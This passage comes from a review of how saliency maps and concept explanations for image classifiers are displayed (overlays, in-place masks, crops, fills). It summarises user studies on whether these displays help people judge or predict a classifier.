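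The error is worst when the photograph does not contain the thing the map is supposed to mark. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that maps where a concept appears in an image, compared scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum with scaling all maps by fixed bounds, which the researchers had estimated from images with and without the concept. Scaling each map separately could look competitive on images that contained the concept. On images without it, this substantially increased the highlighting, because it stretched even a trace of response across the full scale.

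Subtracting the minimum can cause trouble too. The usual formula, called min–max normalisation, is

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that some maps have an exceptionally low minimum, which raises the scaled values across the image. For example, if one stray cell is at −10, the background is at 0 and the object is at 2, scaling the map from 0 to 1 puts the background at 10/12, or 0.83, and the overlay highlights nearly the whole photograph.

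Using one scale for all the pictures makes their magnitudes comparable but hides detail in the weak ones. In the table, the weak map uses less than a quarter of the shared scale. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* therefore uses both separate scales, for studying the pattern in each map, and a shared scale, for comparing maps. A simpler solution is to print the original peak value beside each overlay. Norrenbrock and colleagues scale each feature against its usual activation, and can show strength in a single picture because their features separate clearly into active and inactive.

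Even a shared scale needs care. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* points out that the range of values also varies with an image's context and how much of the object is in the frame. A bottle may therefore look paler because the photographer cut it off at the edge, not because the classifier gave it a lower score.

### How closely people's judgements follow the map

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested whether display settings change what people conclude. They asked 90 participants, 49 from an online recruitment site and 41 college students, to judge whether a saliency map was well aligned with an object. A well-aligned map covers most of the object, stays mostly within it and marks its most characteristic parts. Thirty participants judged heatmaps, thirty judged contours and thirty judged binary masks.

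Each person completed 60 trials. Each trial showed one saliency map at nine settings in a 3 × 3 grid, and the participant selected every version that faithfully captured the object, or none. The masks differed in their threshold, the contour drawings in their lowest contour, and the heatmaps in both cut-offs. Each cell also showed the original photograph next to the map, and a larger copy of the photograph had the object outlined.

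All three groups could therefore see the object and its surroundings throughout. The experiment compares three ways of drawing a saliency map. It does not test opacity or the effect of hiding the context with an in-place mask.

The maps came from Grad-CAM, and the researchers chose doubtful cases. A third of the maps covered too much, a third covered too little, and a third partly overlapped the object. The researchers measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area the two cover. A map that covers too much can have the same ratio as one that covers too little. Suppose an object fills 100 cells of a grid. A map that marks 400 cells, 80 of them on the object, has a ratio of 80/420, or 0.19. A map that marks 25 cells, 20 on the object, has a ratio of 20/105, which is also 0.19.

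People accepted more of the nine versions as the overlap increased, and the number rose faster for contours (a slope of 8.53) and heatmaps (7.96) than for binary masks (4.36). At these slopes, raising the overlap from 0.1 to 0.4 would add about 2.6 accepted versions for contours, 2.4 for heatmaps and 1.3 for masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not statistically significant, though people found contours more mentally demanding. When the overlap was low, the type of drawing made little difference.

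One photograph of a polar bear suggests why the graded displays did better. A participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine, apparently ignoring the dimmer colour around the bear and the dark gap at its waist, while one who saw masks of the same map accepted only three. The masks showed the bear's upper and lower body as two separate pieces and didn't indicate that some of the marked pixels mattered less than others.

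People also accepted more maps that covered too much (3.59 versions out of nine on average) than maps that covered too little (2.41). They accepted the most maps that covered too much when these were shown as contours (4.24) or heatmaps (3.90), and fewer when they were shown as masks (2.63). This tolerance is a risk for anyone checking a model, because an observer may accept a patch of colour that spreads from the bottle over half the table as a map of the bottle, although the classifier may have relied on the table.

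For heatmaps, the lower cut-off influenced people's judgements most. People responded to the full range of values much as they did to narrower ranges with the same midpoint, so designers who keep the full range have little reason to worry that another would work better.

The slopes do not measure accuracy, because no answer was simply right or wrong. They may also exaggerate the weakness of masks, since part of the difference between masks and contour drawings may come from the range of settings rather than from how well people read each kind. A mask shrinks from almost the whole picture to almost nothing as its threshold rises from near 0 to near 1, so some of the nine versions were bound to be poor. A contour drawing changes less, because it keeps its lines near the peak at every setting.

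Even when a map matches an object perfectly, it does not show what the model will answer. Zhao, Li and Berger give the example of a map that fits a beagle well. An observer will expect the answer "beagle", but the model may answer "grass".

### Answering from the photograph

The observer in that example can recognise the beagle and assume that the model did too, without ever using the colours. This is the main weakness of overlays, and it also affects displays that put the map next to the full photograph, as many experiments do.

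Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran an early test with networks whose behaviour they could check. They reported it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a model. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written in the image. The word always matched the picture in one training set and was random in another. They then tested the networks on photographs without words, where a network that had relied on the picture would still do well and one that had relied on the word would do badly.

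Fifty people on Mechanical Turk looked at photographs with their saliency maps, four at a time, and rated how important the picture and the word were to the network. Their ratings gave the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but people who saw maps from the network trained with matching words thought the word mattered more.

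Kim and colleagues computed the maps with two methods, and whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. People could therefore reach different conclusions about the same network depending on which method had produced the map. Most viewers may have drawn the right conclusion from some maps and the wrong one from others, so an average near 50% does not prove that people who looked at the same map disagreed.

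In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Participants could study 12 similar photographs along with the network's results, and half also saw saliency maps beside these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

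The network was right about only six of the 14 photographs. A participant who assumed that the network always sees what a person sees would therefore have scored 43%. Both groups did better than that, but they still leaned towards the assumption. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, and they did worse than chance on the photographs it got wrong. (The paper's results give 46.9% for false detections and 36.7% for missed animals, while its conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8%.)

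The maps did change what people paid attention to. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. This shift could be harmful because contrast and lighting, which also affect a network, have no particular location for an overlay to colour.

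*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) includes the most useful control, a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some worked with everyday categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and others with breeds of dog. A third of the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier.

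| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. An observer who can already see the object learns little from this. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label, significantly reduced accuracy on dog breeds, which most participants did not know well.

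Heatmaps helped more on unaltered ImageNet photographs, when results were weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice. Participants who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.79% of the time, while those who also saw heatmaps were right up to 88.77% of the time. But the group whose heatmap did not depend on the classifier also did better, so at least some of the benefit may come from directing people's attention to the object, which requires no information about the model.

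Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people made better decisions when the heatmap matched the object's location more closely. The correlation was weak at best (0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet) and close to zero in most cases. People recognised good alignment in the experiment by Zhao, Li and Berger, but such alignment is a poor guide to whether a map will help them judge a model.

### Questions about location

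These experiments are several years old, but the 68 studies that Müller reviewed in 2024 had similarly mixed results. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts exceed 47 in total because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They also don't show the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

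Müller found a clearer pattern after sorting the studies by task. Saliency maps rarely helped people classify images, whether the images were easy or hard. They helped most consistently when people had to discover that a model was biased or faulty. Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not what it detected there. If the colour covers a fox's head, the model could have chosen either the right species of fox or the wrong one, but colour on the background can reveal a fault at once.

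The best argument for overlays is that, of the three basic formats, only they show both where the region is and how it relates to everything around it. For example, an isolated crop of Birchfield's white square, from the corner of the automobile pictures, would not show where the square was. An in-place mask would show that it was in the corner, but not that the car was somewhere else. An overlay reveals the fault because it shows the marked corner and the unmarked car together.

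The test by Kim and colleagues seems to contradict this, since whether a network used the picture or the word is also a question of location. The type of map may explain the failure. Kim and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both score individual pixels. Müller describes a later study in which people had to report whether a model relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful. If a map scatters colour over both the cab and the word, viewers cannot tell which one mattered, even with the whole photograph visible.

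A map concentrated on the expected object can discourage people from checking the model's answer. People tend to infer that the model is right when the highlighted areas look informative, and Müller reports that well-placed maps can make them agree with a model whether or not it is correct. Several studies in Müller's review found that maps increased agreement with the model without making people more accurate. In one medical study, maps led physicians to diagnose disease in normal images.

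It is still unclear how much a different display would reduce these problems. Only two of the 68 studies varied how the maps looked. One was the experiment with radiologists, and the other found no difference between heatmaps and blur. The disappointing results for saliency maps therefore come mostly from heatmaps, and they do not show that masks or crops would have worked better.

A newer study, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), has a better design for testing whether people use the colours. The researchers recruited 200 people and chose photographs with at least two different objects. Participants had to name the class the model was focusing on, without knowing which class the researchers had asked it to find. If a photograph contains a dog and a sofa, someone who ignores the colours has no good reason to choose one over the other.

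## Hiding everything outside the region

An in-place mask avoids the main weakness of overlays because observers cannot use the hidden parts of the photograph to answer. Their answers depend on the region, but also on how much of the image stays visible, what fills the rest and how the edge looks.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known test of such a display. LIME estimates how much each patch of an image mattered by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the image. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

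Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning looked at ten photographs that a classifier had labeled as wolves or huskies. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered both questions again. For the misclassified husky, the explanation left the snow visible and hid the dog.

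| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This fault was easy to show with a mask. Snow is a texture, like the grass that people recognised from isolated pieces in the study by Mottaghi and colleagues, and snow without a dog is plainly a poor reason to answer "wolf". The students had just seen the whole photographs, so they knew what the mask was hiding. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking longer about the two wrong answers.

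### Making the mask

The software first ranks the pixels by saliency. When the map is coarse, the order of pixels within a cell depends only on interpolation. Pixels can also tie. Müller and colleagues, who kept 5% of every image visible, made some of their masks from polygons that 25 people had drawn around the most relevant part of each photograph. They counted how many polygons covered each pixel. Many pixels had the same count, so the researchers had to grade the counts more finely to select exactly 5%.

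Leaving a fixed share of the image visible, such as 5%, is simple, but it ignores how much the classifier needs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) instead divided each image into 49 patches and searched for a minimal set that, with everything else hidden, kept the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Ten patches cover a fifth of the image, four times the area that Müller and colleagues left visible, so a 5% mask may hide pixels that the classifier needs.

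The designer then chooses a fill and a sharp or soft edge. For a soft edge, the mask M takes values between 0 and 1 near the boundary. With a black fill and M = 0.5, a bottle pixel of (40, 160, 60) becomes (20, 80, 30), a darker green than in the photograph. An observer may mistake this for a shadow or the curve of the glass.

A participant in *SketchXplain* made a similar mistake. Ten people without clinical training checked photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, such as ragged borders and uneven colour. One display applied a saliency map to the photograph as a mask. The participant mistook the mask's uneven grey for colour variation in the lesion, and also complained that a smooth, blurred boundary hid the lesion's true border. One person's remarks don't show how common the problem is, but a soft mask alters colour and edges, so it is risky whenever the observer has to judge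 either.

### Recognising a scene from 5% of its pixels

Müller and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what a 5% mask leaves visible. They chose 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). From each photograph they made four masked versions with a black fill, which differed in how they had selected the region:

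- **Gaze:** the places where the 25 people had looked longest while classifying the full photograph.
- **Drawing:** the places that the most polygons covered.
- **Grad-CAM:** the top 5% of a Grad-CAM map for ResNet-152, a widely used type of classifier.
- **XRAI:** the top 5% of a map for the same classifier from XRAI, a method that divides the photograph into pieces along visible edges and scores each piece by the importance of its pixels.

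In each trial, a participant read a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw a masked photograph and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The label and photograph matched in half the trials, so guessing would give a 50% error rate. The researchers ran the test twice, with a different group of 24 people each time.

In the first experiment, a wrong label could be any of the other five classes, which made many trials too easy. Someone who read "desert" and then saw a dark square could reject the label without knowing what the square was. When the label was wrong, people did very well with all four kinds of mask, so these trials could not show which masks were better. Overall error rates were 6.0% for gaze, 7.1% for drawing, 9.5% for Grad-CAM and 13.2% for XRAI.

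In the second experiment, the wrong label always named the most similar class, such as "office" for a dining room or "windmill" for a lighthouse. People now had to find something in the region that distinguished the two classes. The table gives their error rates.

| Region selected by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
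| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% |

Overall, people did better with regions that other people had selected. The averages for Grad-CAM and XRAI did not differ significantly, but which method worked better depended on the type of image. On objects, people made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI. On indoor scenes, they made almost three times as many errors with XRAI as with Grad-CAM and were also slower, taking 1,292 milliseconds on average compared with 976.

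The researchers looked at the masked photographs to find out why. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and some of the ground around it, so the mask hid the top, where the two buildings differ most. In dining rooms, it tended to mark the dishes on the table, which identify the room well. XRAI tended to mark single areas with clear edges, such as chair seats, table legs, windows and computer screens. Offices and dining rooms both have chairs and tables, so a table leg does not help tell them apart.

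A dark monitor became an unreadable square once the mask hid the desk and keyboard, even though a computer screen should identify an office. The black fill probably made this worse. If the screen has a pixel value of (20, 20, 25), it differs from the fill by at most 25 levels out of 255 in any color channel, so even its outline is hard to see.

Thirty-two of the participants also rated how well each region showed its class, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings showed the same reversal, with XRAI averaging higher for objects (8.6 against 6.7) and Grad-CAM averaging higher for indoor scenes (7.2 against 4.5).

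The experiments have some limits. Every participant saw four regions from each photograph, one in each block of trials, and could have remembered a lighthouse from an earlier block. The researchers varied the order of the blocks to balance this out, but the four regions were more alike for objects than for scenes, so practice may still have affected the comparison between image types. Lighthouses and windmills are also both tall buildings that differ mainly at the top, where Grad-CAM did badly, so it might have done better with another pair of objects. Finally, there was no condition with full photographs, so the experiments compare ways of selecting a region but do not measure how much the mask itself hurt performance.

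*MorphoSHAP* used a wider range of objects in its recognition test, in which people saw a heatmap next to the masked image. Its method divides the image into connected shapes based on brightness, then estimates how much each shape contributed to the prediction. The mask left only the most important shape visible. For each of the three comparison methods, the researchers left the same area visible, using the highest-ranked pixels. Forty-three people each judged 20 images, choosing one of four classes or "not sure".

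| Method | Correct answers | Share of votes for clearest heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

The methods differed significantly in accuracy but not in how long people took to decide. Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP were only four or five correct answers apart, out of about 200 answers per method, which is too small a gap to call either better for recognition. More surprisingly, people got the most answers right with Grad-CAM but seldom preferred its heatmaps. They voted after the researchers had revealed the original photograph and its label, when they no longer needed the region to recognise anything. In the study by Müller and colleagues, where ratings did match performance, people rated masked photographs. This suggests asking people to rate the display they will use, though the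 two studies differ in too many other ways to prove the point.

### When people have only a moment

*SketchXplain* also tested masked photographs of faces. The researchers showed 176 people a picture for 33 to 167 milliseconds, with random lines before and after it, and asked which of six expressions it conveyed and which facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, they had noticed. The picture could be the full photograph, a saliency map alone, the photograph masked by that map, or one of three kinds of line drawing.

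People recognised expressions better from the masked photograph than from the saliency map alone, which showed only shapeless blobs. When they had more than 33 milliseconds to look, they also recalled more of the facial movements from the masked photograph, but they recalled still more from the sketches that *SketchXplain* generated to emphasise those movements. At 33 milliseconds, people read simple outlines and these sketches better than the full photograph, perhaps because a photograph has too much detail to take in so quickly.

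Most people who check a classifier have more than a thirtieth of a second to look, so the result is more useful as a warning against showing a saliency map without the photograph. Even a partly hidden face is easier to interpret than a map with no face.

A mask can also reinforce what people already think. In interviews with 19 people for the same project, one participant, who had already used the curved mouth to identify the expression, was reassured about an answer because the mask left the mouth visible. Masks may therefore carry the same risk of uncritical agreement as well-placed heatmaps.

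### What the classifier made of the same masks

To find out whether the same regions were enough for the classifier, Müller and colleagues gave the masked photographs to the ResNet-152 they had used for Grad-CAM and XRAI. The model chose among 365 classes, and they counted it as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses.

| Region selected by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
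|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |

People only had to accept or reject one label, so their error rates are not comparable with these percentages, but the patterns can be compared. Both people and the classifier did better on objects with XRAI than with Grad-CAM. But the classifier failed on every indoor scene, including those that people recognised easily from a few dishes.

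Human participants did about equally well with the regions people had selected by gaze and by drawing, while the classifier did far better on objects with the drawn regions. Müller and colleagues suspect that the classifier had trouble with the gaze masks because these often consisted of scattered blobs with sharp edges. People could ignore the fragmentation as long as the important parts were visible.

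Larger regions changed the results again. The researchers raised the visible share in steps of 5%, up to half the image. On indoor scenes, the classifier improved steadily, and XRAI overtook the other methods at about 25%. Once more than 30% of the image was visible, the right class was among the classifier's top five for about 90% of the indoor scenes with XRAI. On objects, by contrast, the classifier tended to get worse as the drawing and XRAI regions grew to include more of the surroundings. (The researchers could not extend the gaze masks far. Only five of the 20 object photographs had enough gaze data to fill even 10% of the image.)

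XRAI ranked the parts of indoor scenes in an order that served the classifier well, although its top 5% was the hardest for people to read. If observers cannot recognise a masked region, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be good but too little of it is visible. Showing the same map at 5%, 15% and 30% would help to distinguish these two cases.

### Choosing a fill that looks like a cover

People are good at recognising partly hidden objects when they can see what is hiding them. The psychologist Albert Bregman demonstrated this in 1981 with fragments of several letter Bs, showing only the parts that an ink blot would leave uncovered. Most people see meaningless shapes until the blot is shown in the gaps, and then they see the letters at once, even though no more of any letter is visible.

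The blot helps because it shows why the fragments stop where they do. Without it, the cut edges look like the real edges of small, strange objects. The same thing can happen with an in-place mask. An observer can assume that the object continues underneath if the fill looks like a cover, but may take the edge of the mask for the edge of the object if the fill looks like part of the scene. A green bottle on plain black could pass for a studio photograph against a dark cloth, and a lit window on black could pass for a house at night.

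King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, measured how much the colour of a cover affects object recognition. They laid horizontal bars across photographs of 80 kinds of object. The bars were always in the same places, and were either black, a main colour of the object or a main colour of the surrounding scene. Participants saw a covered photograph for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered photograph of a similar-looking object for another 150, and said whether the two objects were of the same kind. The analysis included 165 people.

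| Bars | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Colour of the object | 87.1% |
| Colour of the scene | 85.5% |

Bars of any colour lowered people's performance by between 5.7 and 7.5 percentage points, so colour made a much smaller difference than the presence of a cover. Among the three colours, only the difference between black and the scene's colour was statistically significant, which fits the idea that people do worse when a cover blends into the background. However, the bars cut the object into strips and left most of the scene visible, whereas an explanation display with a 5% mask hides nearly everything around the region.

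Black is not the best fill for every photograph. It stood out in most of the pictures that King and colleagues used, but it is the same colour as a dark monitor. A mid-grey fill of (128, 128, 128) would differ from the monitor by more than 100 levels in each channel. For varied photographs, it is safer to use a fill that rarely occurs in any of them, such as diagonal stripes or vivid purple. A thin line around the region would also help observers see where the photograph ends.

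By this reasoning, realistic fills are the worst for human observers, because someone who does not know that an inpainted background is invented may judge it along with the real pixels. A blurred fill is less misleading, but observers may still recognise the kitchen from the part the mask was supposed to hide. The classifier responds to fills differently than people do, so the best fill for people may not be the best for testing the model.

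### What the outline gives away

If a mask follows the edge of a bottle exactly, most people would still say "bottle" even if someone painted the visible part flat green, because the silhouette is enough to identify it. A correct answer in a recognition test therefore doesn't prove that the observer recognised anything inside the region. People recognised about half of the objects that Mottaghi and colleagues had reduced to lines.

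The outline of the visible region often comes from a different source than the importance scores. XRAI divides the photograph along visible edges with a standard algorithm that doesn't use the classifier, and MorphoSHAP finds its shapes from the brightness of the image. Both methods use the classifier only afterwards, to score the pieces. Someone who sees a cleanly cut-out bottle may conclude that the classifier separated it from the table, but the algorithm that divided the photograph did that. The classifier may have responded only to the label on the bottle.

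The outline of a Grad-CAM region reveals less about the object because it is usually a rounded blob. But a round patch of fur on a plain background may mislead viewers by looking like a furry ball. The blocky regions in Shitole and colleagues' work have a similar weakness, although they are easier to recognise as pieces of a grid.

People do not seem to need an exact outline to recognize an object. In the *MorphoSHAP* study, they did about as well with Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels as with a connected shape of the same area. A blob that extends past an object's edge includes some background, so the observer can still see the object's real contour. The study did not separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the contents, because the methods also marked different places.

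A researcher can measure the effect of the outline by showing some observers only the silhouette, with the region filled in one flat colour. If 60% of observers name the object from the silhouette and 85% from the masked photograph, only the extra 25 points can be due to the region's contents. In an ordinary display, widening the region by a fixed margin makes the outline less informative but also reveals pixels that the explanation did not mark.

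### Predicting the classifier from several masks

Shitole and colleagues used masked images in a prediction test. They observed that a classifier can often recognise an image in several ways. It may identify a goldfinch from the head alone, and equally well from a wing and part of the tail. They searched each image for sets of patches that were each enough for the classifier to give a confident answer. When the sets could share at most one patch, they found up to about five per image, depending on the search method. A single mask would show only one of these sets and could suggest that the classifier needed exactly those patches.

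Their display, a structured attention graph, shows up to three such sets as masked images, each with the classifier's confidence. Below each image, the graph shows copies with one more patch removed and the new confidence for each. If removing a patch lowers the confidence from 95% to 50%, for example, the viewer can see that the patch mattered in that combination. The graph doesn't continue below images that score less than 40%.

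Sixty students in three groups saw ten photographs, each in two versions with different parts hidden. They had to choose the version that the classifier would more confidently give the original label. They answered once without an explanation and once with a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a heatmap from another method, I-GOS. People with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, while those with heatmaps got 5.3 (Grad-CAM) and 5.4 (I-GOS), close to the 5 expected from guessing. People with the graph were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were almost equally confident either way.

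*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the same team's review of its own work, reports the improvement as a rise from 57% to 86%. The 57% appears to be the score without any explanation. The heatmaps did not improve on that score and may have lowered it slightly, perhaps because they drew attention to only one of the possible explanations.

The whole gain cannot be credited to masks, because the graph also showed several explanations instead of one, gave the classifier's confidence for each, and let people click on an answer to highlight the most relevant masked images. Its pictures also looked like the test questions, since both were photographs with parts hidden, while people with heatmaps had to work out what hiding a part would do. According to the review, the test also used images with multiple explanations, for which a single heatmap is weakest.

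Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more people to test two reduced versions of the graph. Without the click highlighting, accuracy fell to 66%, according to the review, but was still significantly higher than with either heatmap. People also scored significantly lower when they had the highlighting but saw only the top row of masked images, without the copies that had a patch removed. The highlighting and the extra copies therefore both contributed to accuracy, and neither is inherent to masks. People took about 70% longer with the full graph than with a heatmap, even though the highlighting helped them find the relevant images.

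## Showing the region as a cropped and rescaled cut-out

A masked photograph takes up as much room as the full one, even if it shows only a twentieth of the picture. In a crop, the region fills the frame, so a designer can fit twenty legible examples on one page.

Cropping matters most for concepts, which people judge from several examples at once. Suppose a model responds to stripes on a sofa, a zebra and a pedestrian crossing. In the full photographs, the stripes are in different places among furniture, grass and traffic. In a row of crops, the shared pattern stands out because little else is visible.

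A row of crops can also suggest what the model detected, which a heatmap does not specify. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) turns to concepts for this reason. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an astronaut on the moon whom a classifier labelled "shovel". A heatmap of the photograph did not explain the mistake. The CRAFT method matched parts of the photograph to two concepts from the class "shovel", which the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants to shovel snow, and the astronaut's trousers apparently produced a similar response in the classifier. The researchers chose these names by interpreting example images, so the explanation depends on how well people can interpret such images.

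### How ACE and CRAFT make their crops

ACE, the concept method of Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans. It divides each photograph three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures, which gives about 7,250 segments per class. ACE then resizes each segment to the classifier's input size, fills the space around it with mid-grey (117.5 on the scale from 0 to 255) and runs the result through the classifier.

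A clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 groups by their features in a late layer of the network. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group. It discards groups that come from only one or a few photographs, since a single lawn can produce many similar pieces of grass. TCAV scores how much each remaining group matters to the class.

Because ACE resizes the segments before it groups them, their original size and proportions do not affect the grouping. In one case it put two car windows in the same concept although one was twice as big as the other. The crops therefore represent the grouping step fairly well, but they are a poorer guide to how the classifier normally works, since it receives each window at its original size, inside the whole photograph.

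Fel and colleagues object to the grey fill because it can affect the features and therefore the concepts derived from them. CRAFT instead cuts patches out of the photographs, background included, and resizes them. Many classifiers train on crops, so these patches are more like their training data than a segment surrounded by grey. If the patch is square, resizing it to a square input also preserves its proportions. The drawback is that one patch may contain several things, such as a chainsaw, a hand and some leaves.

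CRAFT allows for this by treating each patch as a mixture of concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single group. It puts the features of all the patches in a table A, with one row per patch, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to A:

A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W describes a concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one patch contains. With three concepts, a row of (0.9, 0.2, 0) would mean the patch contains mostly the first concept, a little of the second and none of the third. To display a concept, the software picks the patches with the highest values for it. For the class "chain saw", the researchers interpreted six concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

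Showing only the strongest matches makes a concept look more uniform than it is, because viewers never see the doubtful cases. The online gallery for *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a newer method for finding concepts, counters this by showing each concept's typical and weakest matches as well as its strongest.

### Finding the intruder

In the intruder test by Ghorbani and colleagues, about 30 people tried to find the intruder among six images, in 15 questions with concepts from ACE and 15 with concepts labelled by hand. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, while guessing would give 17%. Both scores were nearly perfect, so the test was too easy to show whether either kind of concept was clearer.

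Fel and colleagues made the task harder by showing five crops from one class, with the intruder taken from a different concept of the same class. They also compared concepts from two layers of the network. In a late layer, the features of images from the same class become increasingly alike, because the network's final step only has to separate the classes. Different patterns can then blend into one concept whose crops look like a jumble.

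To separate such patterns, CRAFT takes the 10% of patches that contain the most of a concept and repeats the factorisation with features from an earlier layer, which produces sub-concepts. For example, a concept from photographs of parachutes might mix canopies with harnesses, and the earlier layer might separate the two.

| Participants | Concepts (later layer) | Sub-concepts (earlier layer) |
|---|---|---|
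| 36 machine-learning experts | 70.19% | 74.81% |
| 37 laypeople | 61.08% | 67.03% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The improvement with sub-concepts was statistically significant for laypeople (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). It was also small. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind, and both groups averaged less than one more correct answer with sub-concepts than with concepts. In a second task, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the concept or the sub-concept. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time, which suggests that its examples looked more alike.

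The scores of 99% for ACE and 70% for CRAFT don't show that ACE produces clearer concepts, because ACE's intruders may have been easier to spot. CRAFT's intruder came from the same class as the other images. Concepts from one class often share colours and backgrounds, so a chainsaw blade is hard to pick out among chainsaw engines. Ghorbani and colleagues say only that their intruder was conceptually different, so it could have been as obvious as a piece of asphalt among faces. The studies also used different classifiers, participants and ways of cutting up the photographs. When Fel and colleagues compared the methods in a prediction test, people who saw only CRAFT's concepts scored higher than people who saw ACE's in all three scenarios.

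Rescaling can also give the intruder away. If ACE divides a 1024 × 1024 photograph into 80 segments, a typical one has the area of a square about 114 pixels wide. With 15 segments, the square is about 264 pixels wide. To show both at 224 × 224, the software has to enlarge the smaller segment, which blurs it, and shrink the larger one, which stays sharp. An observer could find a sharp intruder among five blurred crops without recognising any of them. Researchers can avoid this by choosing intruders of about the same original size as the other examples.

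Ghorbani and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the more meaningful of two sets of pictures. One set contained four segments from a single concept, and the other contained four random segments from the same class. People chose the concept set 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

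In the naming task, each segment appeared with the photograph it came from, so the results do not show how well people can name isolated crops. In one question, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". People who see the whole photograph can easily name the person instead of the part that ACE selected. Without the photograph, they might agree more often on a face but less often on a patch of fur.

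### Prototypes and matching patches

Observers using a prototype display must judge whether two patches match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that ProtoPNet needs a real picture for each prototype, so training makes the prototype identical to the features of a patch in a training photograph. The software then crops the area of that photograph where the prototype responds most strongly, which may not be exactly the area that produced the features.

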